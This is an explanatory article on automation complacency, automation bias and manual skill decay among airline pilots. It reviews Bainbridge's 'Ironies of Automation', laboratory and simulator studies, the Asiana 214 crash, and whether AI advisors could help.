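# Automation complacency on the flight deck and AI advisors for pilots

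## What pilots do on an automated flight deck

Computers steer an airliner for most of a flight, while two pilots give them instructions and monitor the results. The systems seldom fail, and since the 1980s researchers have studied how long periods of monitoring reliable automation affect people. One effect they describe is automation complacency, in which pilots check an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Another is that pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it. One proposed remedy is an AI advisor, which gives pilots information, asks them questions or makes recommendations but does not operate the aircraft.

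### An ordinary flight

Before a two-hour flight, for example, the captain and the first officer (the second pilot) sit at the gate and load the route into the flight management system. This computer stores the planned route, altitudes and speeds, and calculates the path, fuel and arrival time. The pilots also enter the aircraft's weight and the runway they expect to use. A wrong entry can affect everything the computer calculates later.

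They also settle who will be the pilot flying and who will be the pilot monitoring. Either pilot can take either role, so the captain may fly the outbound leg and the first officer the return. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for airlines, makes the pilot flying responsible for the aircraft's path and speed whether the automatic systems are on or off. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) says the pilot monitoring must monitor the state of the aircraft and its systems, call out deviations from the intended path, and intervene if necessary. The industry used to call this person the "pilot not flying". The FAA began to favour the newer term in 2003 because it thought it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do.

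During take-off the pilot flying steers and raises the nose by hand, while the autothrottle (autothrust on Airbus aircraft) usually sets engine power. The pilot monitoring calls out speeds and watches the engine instruments. Soon after take-off the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to hold or change the aircraft's direction, altitude and rate of climb. The flight management system then supplies the route, the autopilot steers along it and the autothrottle adjusts the power.

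Each of these systems has several modes, which are settings that determine what target the system holds and how. In one mode the autopilot follows the stored route; in another it holds a compass heading the pilot has selected. Modes get confusing when they control speed, because either the autopilot or the autothrottle may be holding it. In a climb, the engines can stay at a fixed power while the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In level flight, the autopilot is holding the altitude, so the autothrottle has to hold the speed by changing the power. A pilot who wrongly believes the autothrottle is holding the speed may have few ways to notice the mistake other than checking the airspeed. Short labels on the main display show which modes are active, and some modes change automatically, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. The FAA therefore recommends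 that pilots read the labels after every change they select and again after any distraction.

During the climb, air traffic controllers issue new altitudes, headings and radio frequencies. Typically the pilot monitoring answers the radio, the pilot flying sets the new target, and both check that the aircraft responds. Cruise is longer and quieter. The pilot flying watches the flight path and automation modes while the pilot monitoring compares fuel with the plan and collects weather reports. The crew's remaining work in cruise is mostly judgement, such as deciding whether to go around a storm or whether conditions at the destination call for a diversion to another airport.

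The crew gets busier again during the descent. A controller may change the runway at short notice, and the crew must then reprogram the computer while descending. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, advises crews in this situation to switch to simpler modes, such as a plain heading, and reprogram once there is time. On the final approach, the pilot monitoring calls out any drift above or below the correct path. In an example FAA procedure, if the pilot flying ignores two successive challenges, the pilot monitoring announces that they are taking control and climbs away. In most landings, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and touches down by hand.

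The FAA found from operational data that pilots, on average, fly manually for only a small part of flight time, usually just take-off and landing.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this division of work might backfire. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected.

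1. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for any of them.
2. Two jobs remain: checking that the automatic system works, and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it does not.
3. Taking over needs manual skill, and manual skill decays without use. What suffers most is the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. A practised operator brings the process to a new value in a few smooth moves. An unpractised one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy input.
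4. Taking over also needs thought. People retrieve knowledge readily only if they use it often, and they need a current picture of the process as well. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture. Someone whom an alarm pulls in has had no such half-hour.
5. Takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator at that moment should be more skilled than average and less loaded, and is likely to be the reverse.
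6. Monitoring does not keep the operator ready. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments reported in 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person has no way to check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

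So automation leaves the operator with a task that is, in her words, "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process by hand. She added that the first supervisors of automated plants had been manual operators and relied on skills their successors would never acquire. She also argued that the most successful automated systems, which need a human least often, may need the largest investment in human training.

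This five-page conceptual paper draws on other people's experiments, and its argument needs adjusting before it applies to airliners. Pilots are worse off than many plant operators in that they cannot shut down an aircraft in flight when in doubt. They are better off in that they hand-fly most take-offs and landings, practise emergencies in simulators, and have radio calls and altitude changes to break up their monitoring. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which very little happens, so it probably overstates the problem for a busy descent and fits a night cruise better. Researchers would need to measure attention and skill separately to find out how much of the argument holds for pilots.

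### Four problems under one name

People often use "complacency" to mean any of four problems. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Complacency, in the strict sense, means checking too little. According to SKYbrary, pilots who always fly with the autothrottle engaged can quickly lose the habit of scanning their speed, and then fail to notice even large deviations when the autothrottle disengages or malfunctions. SKYbrary cites the 2009 crash of a Boeing 737 at Amsterdam, in which the crew did not notice that the engines were at idle during the approach. It is plausible that they missed this because autothrottles had been reliable for years, but that is an inference the accident does not establish.

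Automation bias occurs when a pilot relies on an automated cue or recommendation instead of searching for information, and so repeats the automation's omissions and errors. Suppose a pilot types too low a weight into the tablet that calculates take-off speeds. The software accepts the number and returns speeds that are too low, and the crew uses them. SKYbrary attributes this kind of error to the assumption that if the machine accepted the data, the data must be fine. But the device may have no way to check whether the entries are consistent. The FAA asks airlines to counter this with "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare a result with whatever else they know, such as the speeds they would expect for a full aircraft.

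A pilot is out of the loop when they have not followed what the automation is doing and so take over slowly or badly. They have lost situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening to the aircraft and around it, what it means and what will happen next. In 2013 the crew of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco used an unfamiliar level of automation and did not notice that this had caused the autothrottle to set the engines to idle. According to SKYbrary, they then put off the decision to abandon the landing until it was no longer possible.

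The Amsterdam crew is almost as good an example here, since pilots can lose situational awareness by checking too little. They can also lose it without being complacent. The FAA describes an airline whose manual required a pilot to make a passenger announcement as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, just when new altitudes and frequencies were likely to arrive. The announcement took that pilot out of the loop at a critical point, and the airline dropped the requirement.

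Loss of skill is a different kind of problem. Pilots can lose manual skill, which is controlling the aircraft's path by hand and scanning the instruments to do so, and cognitive flying skill, which includes tracking position, planning the next step and recognising a failure. For example, an airline might forbid its pilots to hand-fly with the autothrottle off. If the autothrottle breaks after a year of this, a pilot who has to fly a long visual approach with manual power may struggle to hold the speed steady because they are out of practice, even though they are alert and know exactly what has failed.

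The first three problems can appear within a single flight. Automation bias can occur in a single decision, and a pilot can fall out of the loop in the minutes a conversation takes. Complacency also builds with every uneventful flight. Skills fade over months or longer, and paying closer attention during a flight will not restore them.

Accident investigators do not always separate these four problems. Advisers to the FAA have named the San Francisco accident, Colgan Air flight 3407 and Air France flight 447 as the leading examples of monitoring failure. That term describes what the crews missed without identifying which problem caused them to miss it. The distinction matters when designing a remedy, because an alarm that catches every speed deviation makes up for a lapse of attention but also gives pilots one less reason to scan the airspeed themselves.

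### The safety record

Airliners have nevertheless become much safer as they have become more automated. For 2025, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported 2.2 accidents and 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures on scheduled flights. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), put the rate for all accidents at 1.32 per million flights. The two bodies define an accident differently and cover different sets of flights, so their rates are not comparable. Over a longer period, IATA recorded one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

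Linking the improvement to automation requires accident rates by type of aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. The rates below are the latest available ten-year averages for each generation. Those for the first two are older because Airbus plots a generation only while it makes more than a million flights a year.

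| Generation | In service from | What it brought | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection | 0.04 |

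In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs go to computers, which move the control surfaces. Envelope protection software limits inputs that would stall the aircraft or roll it too steeply. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* credits this protection with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91% between the third and fourth generations of aircraft.

These are a manufacturer's figures, and Airbus aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Airbus gives part of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture, all of which improved over the same decades. The gap is still about three to one between the third and fourth generations. That is the fairest comparison because both rates cover the same ten years. However, Airbus leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, which involved a fourth-generation Boeing 787, because investigators have not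 yet settled the cause. It also places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, so accidents that automation helped to cause are counted in the less automated group.

Even allowing generously for all this, it is hard to argue that pilots should go back to dials and hand-flying. But accident rates measure the combined performance of pilots and machines. They do not count the flights on which a pilot caught a machine's error or a machine caught a pilot's, so a low rate is weak evidence that monitoring works well.

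The table also mixes envelope protection, which acts on the controls, with navigation displays and terrain warnings, which only inform the crew. The crew still have to turn or climb themselves. Airbus associates these displays and warnings with an 87% fall, from the second generation of aircraft to the third, in the rate of accidents in which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground. Systems that only inform the crew therefore have a good record too, at least when the message is simple and urgent.

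### Advising and acting

An AI co-pilot, a system that carries out flight tasks itself or can take control, would continue the progression from the autopilot to envelope protection, and Bainbridge's argument would apply to it directly. The case for an AI advisor is that the pilot still flies the aircraft and makes the decisions, and so has a reason to stay attentive and regular practice.

Bainbridge argued that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the actions unaided, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Pilots may also stop checking a good AI advisor because, like an autothrottle, it is nearly always right. A wrong recommendation that they adopt can introduce an error into a decision as easily as a mistyped weight can.

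Whether a system that advises pilots can avoid the harms of one that acts for them may depend on whether the concern is the pilot's attention, the quality of the decision or skill over the years. A design that does well on one of these could do badly on another.

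## Why reliable automation weakens monitoring

Pilots can read only one instrument at a time, and a modern flight deck has dozens. Checking the airspeed takes time away from the map, the fuel and the approach chart, so pilots have to choose how often to look at each. In the psychologist Christopher Wickens's model, four factors influence where people look: how much a display stands out, how much effort it takes to look at it, how often it changes, and how much its information matters.

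While an autothrottle is holding the speed, the airspeed indicator almost always shows the number the pilot expects. After several hundred glances that reveal nothing new, most people will look less often. The autothrottle rarely fails, so looking less often seldom causes problems, and the habit grows. A second task, such as reprogramming the flight computer after a late runway change, reduces monitoring further because it is obviously useful, while one more look at the airspeed will probably change nothing.

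### What a check is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to skip a check. Suppose an unnoticed failure costs 1,000 units and a check costs 0.2 units, which is the value of whatever else the pilot would have done in that second or two. Suppose also that a check always reveals a failure in time to prevent the loss. A check is then worth making when

probability of failure × loss > cost of the check

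Suppose a missed failure does 1,000 units of harm and a check takes effort equivalent to 0.2 units. If the system has failed on 1 in every 1,000 occasions when the pilot might check it, a check prevents 1 unit of harm on average, five times the effort it takes. At 1 in 10,000, it prevents 0.1 units, or half the effort. The break-even rate is 1 in 5,000. A pilot who stops checking is therefore complacent in the strict sense with the less reliable system, because its failure rate warrants a check, but not with the more reliable one, even if it fails that day.

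The cost of a check varies during a flight. If a busy descent raises it to 2 units, even the 1-in-1,000 check stops paying.

Pilots also don't know the failure rate and can't reliably judge it from their own experience. Someone who checks the less reliable system 500 times has a 61% chance of finding no failures, compared with 95% for the more reliable system. Finding no failures in 500 checks is therefore weak evidence of which system the pilot has, and it could persuade a careful person to stop checking a system that still needs it.

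An average failure rate can also mislead. An autothrottle is more likely to do something unexpected just after a pilot changes modes than in the middle of a quiet cruise, so a pilot who cuts back evenly on checks will skip some of the most useful ones.

### Constant and changing reliability

Early attempts to produce complacency in the laboratory had mixed results. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task and an aid that advised them on how to keep aircraft apart. The aid failed twice in each two-hour session. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, reports that participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second, whereas growing complacency should have made them slower still.

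Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a busier task because they suspected that the earlier participants had had too little else to do. Pilots' incident reports had linked complacency to doing several jobs at once. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives details of what appears to be the first experiment, whose participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43, none of them airline pilots.

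These participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. They also supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. Normally the software lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press a key.

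The researchers varied how many faults the software missed:

| Reliability | Faults the software caught, out of 16 per block | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

In the first ten minutes the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. In every block after that, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. Both groups had done well, and about equally well, when they watched the gauges without any automation. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

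In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This is good evidence that having a second task contributes to weaker monitoring.

When reliability was constant, participants did about as badly at 56.25% reliability as at 87.5%. This is odd because, on the cost-benefit reasoning above, those who had to catch seven faults every ten minutes should have watched the gauges more closely than those who had to catch two. They had three and a half times as much to gain from watching.

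The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an impression of a device when they first meet it and do not revisit it if the device keeps behaving the same way. A participant might decide early on that the software takes care of the gauges, and would have a reason to reconsider only if its performance varied. This is plausible, but the experiment measured key presses and did not test what participants believed. With only 24 people spread across the schedules, it could also have missed a real effect of reliability. Tan and colleagues (2026) did find such an effect among 60 people. Those who started with a 90% reliable system reported small, unannounced drops in reliability less often than those who started at 75%.

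It is unclear how far the 1993 result applies to airline pilots. The researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel while supervising the gauges, so participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Everyone received the same instruction, so this cannot explain the gap between the groups. The automation was also far less reliable than any on an airliner. Participants met failures every few minutes, while a pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. The researchers suggested that complacency could still be a problem with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

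Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen in a 1997 experiment, but people still monitored them poorly when the automation's reliability was constant, according to Prinzel.

### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied two kinds of error among pilots who flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials. In an omission error, a pilot fails to deal with a problem because the automation did not point it out. In a commission error, a pilot acts on an automated message that is wrong.

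Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that there were five indicators of an engine fire besides the warning message. When a false engine fire message appeared, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

A real fire can destroy an aircraft, and airliners can fly with one engine shut down, so a pilot in doubt might reasonably shut the engine down. Aviation Today also raises the possibility that a pilot who has not been following events closely will assume they have missed something before they suspect the computer.

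However, if pilots had knowingly made that trade, we would expect them to remember that the other indicators did not agree with the message. Mosier and colleagues found instead that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Some may never have looked at the other indicators, while others may have looked and seen what the message had led them to expect. Both possibilities are hard to reconcile with a deliberate weighing of the risks.

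The researchers also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Looking back through the data, they found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether an airline could use this finding, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

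Two further studies, one with students and one with professional pilots, compared crews with people working alone. Automation bias persisted in the crews, even though a second person could catch what the first missed. It also persisted when the researchers improved the displays and when they explicitly trained people to verify what the automation was doing. Crews even had the same false memories of the engine fire. However, students who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer omission errors.

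A second pilot probably adds so little protection here because both pilots read the same message, and if one starts to act on it, the other has one more reason to believe it. The second pilot provides an independent check only by consulting another source, such as the engine temperature.

### Where pilots look and what they think about

An engine shutdown does not show whether the pilot failed to look at the other instruments or looked at them without taking them in. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye-tracking to separate these two failures. Twenty experienced 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several events that made the automation difficult to manage.

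The pilots looked at basic values such as speed and altitude much more than at the labels that show the active modes. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected themselves or to notice when a mode changed automatically. At other times they looked at the label but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do.

Sarter and colleagues traced some of these problems to displays that made the automation hard to follow and to gaps in pilots' knowledge of complicated modes. These causes are different from complacency. A pilot who does not know what a mode does needs better training or a clearer display, and will gain little from reading the mode's label more often.

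Pilots can also look at the right display while thinking about something else. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) put 18 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation the pilots used. During the flight, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the specific task at hand, had a higher-level thought about the flight, or were thinking about something unrelated to it (Nature World News, 2014).

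The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* reports that pilots in Casner and Schooler's study had more "big picture" thoughts about the flight when they used the higher level of automation, and no more unrelated thoughts. The pilots' minds were more likely to wander when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required nothing from them.

Automation does free up some attention for planning ahead, as its designers intended. Yet *What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) mentions earlier studies in which pilots of automated aircraft sometimes could not say where they were when asked. Both can be true, since pilots may use the spare attention to plan, then let their attention drift once the plan is complete.

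The experiment probably understates how much pilots' minds wander on a long flight. It relied on what 18 pilots were willing to report, and a researcher's frequent questions likely kept them more alert than they would be on an overnight ocean flight. In a separate simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2014) linked unrelated thoughts during automated flight to performance on the mental tasks of flying, so mind wandering may also affect skill.

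Casner told The Christian Science Monitor that he would like computers to let pilots participate more during the smooth stretches of a flight. An AI advisor could try to do this by asking a pilot about weather or alternative airports during the cruise. The questions would need to be relevant to the flight, or answering them could become another distraction from the instruments.

### One account of both errors

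In a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. In one case a person pays too little attention to a system that is running by itself. In the other they pay too little attention to the evidence for or against a system's message. Their account runs roughly as follows:

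1. People differ in how readily they trust automation. A system that performs well and consistently makes any of them more willing to trust it.
2. When other tasks compete for attention, people economise on the automated task. They look at the underlying information less, or they look at it without taking it in.
3. Usually the system is right and nothing bad happens. People take this as confirmation that they were checking enough, and they may check even less next time.
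4. Eventually the system fails or gives a wrong message. People who have not looked at other information may miss the failure or follow the wrong message. If they notice the error, they may check more carefully for a while.

The third step explains how a habit can develop without anyone deciding to be careless. It also suggests why expertise offers little protection. An experienced pilot knows more about how to recognise a failure but has also seen the system work correctly many more times. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

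They were equally pessimistic about automation bias. They said it affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. But some evidence suggests that training can reduce it, as with the students who made fewer omission errors after training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some people experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough. Experiencing a system's failures seems to be more effective than being told that it can fail.

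Prinzel found that people who were confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but they were also worse at using the automation to manage their workload and more prone to other unhelpful states of mind. An airline that tries to make its pilots more sceptical might therefore also increase their workload.

The account identifies many things that affect checking, but it does not predict how much a particular pilot will check on a particular flight. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already warned that individual differences are large and that trust, workload and risk interact in ways that make people's use of automation hard to predict.

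### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Early definitions described an unflattering state of mind. In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". The coding manual for NASA's collection of pilots' incident reports described it as self-satisfaction that might lead to a lack of vigilance. An investigator who calls a crew complacent can therefore seem to be explaining an accident while mainly criticising the crew.

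Prinzel gives the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed just after taking off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed. US investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to use the checklist that would have caught this, and listed the failure of a warning system as a contributing factor. Prinzel goes further and blames "complacent reliance" on automation. That may be right, but a crew could also skip a checklist because someone interrupted them, and we can't tell which happened from the missed checklist alone.

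Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, criticised several popular terms in the field, including complacency. They argued that the term replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into anything more basic. If pilots miss a failure because they are complacent, and the evidence that they are complacent is that they missed the failure, the explanation is circular and impossible to disprove.

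Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected on different grounds. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure is therefore not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked, then show that they checked less often.

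Suppose a million pilots each have one occasion to check the system that fails once in 10,000 times, and all of them sensibly skip the check. About 100 of them will miss a failure. Investigators who study only those 100 flights may well call the pilots complacent, without seeing that the roughly 999,900 others also skipped the check.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that a large body of evidence supports constructs like these, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that they lead to falsifiable predictions. The 1993 experiment fits this defence. The researchers set the automation's reliability themselves and predicted which group would miss more failures before they had the results, so the explanation was not circular.

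That reply does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because the 1993 experiment counted missed failures but had no standard for how often people should have looked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to such a standard. In their simulation of a process plant, they listed the readings a person needed to verify each automated diagnosis and compared these with the readings the person opened. People often opened too few, and those who opened the fewest were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

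Complacency therefore seems to be a real effect that researchers can demonstrate when they control the conditions and know how much checking is enough. Accident investigators rarely have either advantage. Even in the laboratory, the effect has been easier to describe than to explain. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of the effect. According to the paper, researchers understood well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, for example by periodically returning control to the operator, but lacked a strong psychological theory of it.

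### Asiana flight 214

The 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 in San Francisco shows how hard it is to apply these ideas to an accident. The plane struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The pilot monitoring was his instructor, and a third pilot observed from a seat behind them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. But the autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so it began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

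In that mode, moving the levers by hand caused the autothrottle to switch to "hold". It stayed on, but it left the levers wherever the pilot put them and no longer controlled the speed. The system worked as Boeing had designed it. In SKYbrary's shorter account, the autothrottle itself sets the engines to idle, which makes the event sound more like a malfunction than it was.

None of the three pilots noticed the change to "hold". At 500 feet, the height by which Asiana required an approach to be stable, the airspeed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, so a pilot who glanced only at the airspeed would have been reassured. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, which was much too fast. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until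 they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of the airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. It does not mention complacency or reliance on automation. In a separate finding, the NTSB said the crew probably failed to monitor the airspeed properly because of their expectations, high workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It did not estimate how much each factor contributed.

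The NTSB also found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. It listed the systems' complexity as a contributing factor, and criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing them inadequately. This makes the accident a poor example of complacency in the strict sense. The captain seems to have expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed when it was not designed to. He might have formed that belief after years with reliable autothrottles, or after training that left out an exception. Checking the airspeed a few seconds after the mode changed would have helped him in either case, but reading the mode label would have helped only if he knew what "hold" meant, a problem Sarter and colleagues had observed in the simulator.

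Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB thought the captain might have recognised the falling speed and added power if he had flown more by hand.

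## How flying skills fade and what practice preserves

The NTSB thought more hand-flying might have helped the Asiana captain. That assumes pilots lose skill when automation does the flying, and that practice would preserve it. The evidence for both assumptions is stronger for some skills than others.

### Why some skills last longer

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a classic study of forgetting. They trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. People who had learned to scan the instruments and move the controls well could still do both. They had lost much more of their mental skills, such as recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising when something was abnormal.

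A likely reason is that the aircraft gives pilots more help with flying by hand than with remembering what to do next. A pilot holding a heading by hand sees it drift, corrects it, and sees at once whether the correction worked. But nothing on a basic instrument panel reminds the pilot to look up the next altitude on the chart. A pilot who forgets may fly on for several minutes while everything seems normal.

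Bainbridge expected the fine judgement of control movements to decline most. The 1971 results suggest otherwise, at least over four months and for people who had learned well.

Manual flying also has a mental part. For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) interviewed expert pilots, who described predicting what the aircraft would do. For example, a pilot who knows roughly which nose angle and power setting will give a certain speed can set both and make only small corrections. If those predictions get worse, the pilot has to correct more often and has less attention left for the airspeed. On a Boeing 737, the engines hang below the wings, so adding power also pushes the nose up, and a late speed correction can upset the descent as well.

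### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Airline pilots fly regularly, but they leave much of the work to computers. To test how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours. In a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, the pilots flew arrivals into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. Another 747 pilot sat beside them and did what they asked, but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

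The researchers withdrew the automation in stages. First, the autopilot and autothrottle flew the programmed route. Then the pilots steered by hand with the help of the autothrottle and the flight director, which shows on the main display which way to steer. Finally, they flew on "raw data", using only the basic instrument readings. All 16 pilots had trained to do this, but only two said they practised it at least sometimes. Eleven said they sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director.

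The pilots' manual skills mostly held up. During the arrival, those flying by hand strayed from one of 96 assigned courses. They missed 18 of 96 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final approach with raw data, one pilot drifted too far from the localiser, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, and two from the glide slope, the beam that marks the correct descent path. They noticed quickly and abandoned the approach.

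The worst results came in the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing. According to the paper's table, the pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when hand-flying with raw data and only 2 in the other hand-flown condition, but a sentence in the paper's text reverses the two figures.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All of them had learned how to do this and none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, and fifteen reached it without difficulty. After that they made many more mistakes:

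- Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and did not descend to it.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Six did not fly the published heading for the missed approach.

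Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors. Nearly all the pilots could work the beacon equipment, so Casner and colleagues concluded that they had erred because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out where the aircraft was and deciding what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping this mental picture up to date was "flat-out intellectual work".

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about instrument faults and then introduced three faults.

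| What the pilots did (out of 16) | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | Wrong airspeed on every indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Identified the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. All five who did not compare the altimeters left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who did.

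The airspeed fault was harder because pilots had no correct reading to find. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the control column shook, a warning that the wings were about to stall, or lose much of their lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, and the rest had between four and thirteen. Pilots who said their airline gave them practice with puzzling instruments did no better, perhaps because that practice covered only a few familiar failures.

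About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive flying skills by following what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their minds wander. This is plausible, but with only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The questions also covered only one day in a simulator, so the answers are a poor guide to how closely a pilot has paid attention over years of flying.

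The researchers also had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Airline pilots steer by hand on most flights they land but almost never navigate by beacons, so some of the gap between their manual and cognitive skills may come from practising one more than the other. The 1971 study is better evidence on this point, because its participants stopped practising both kinds of skill.

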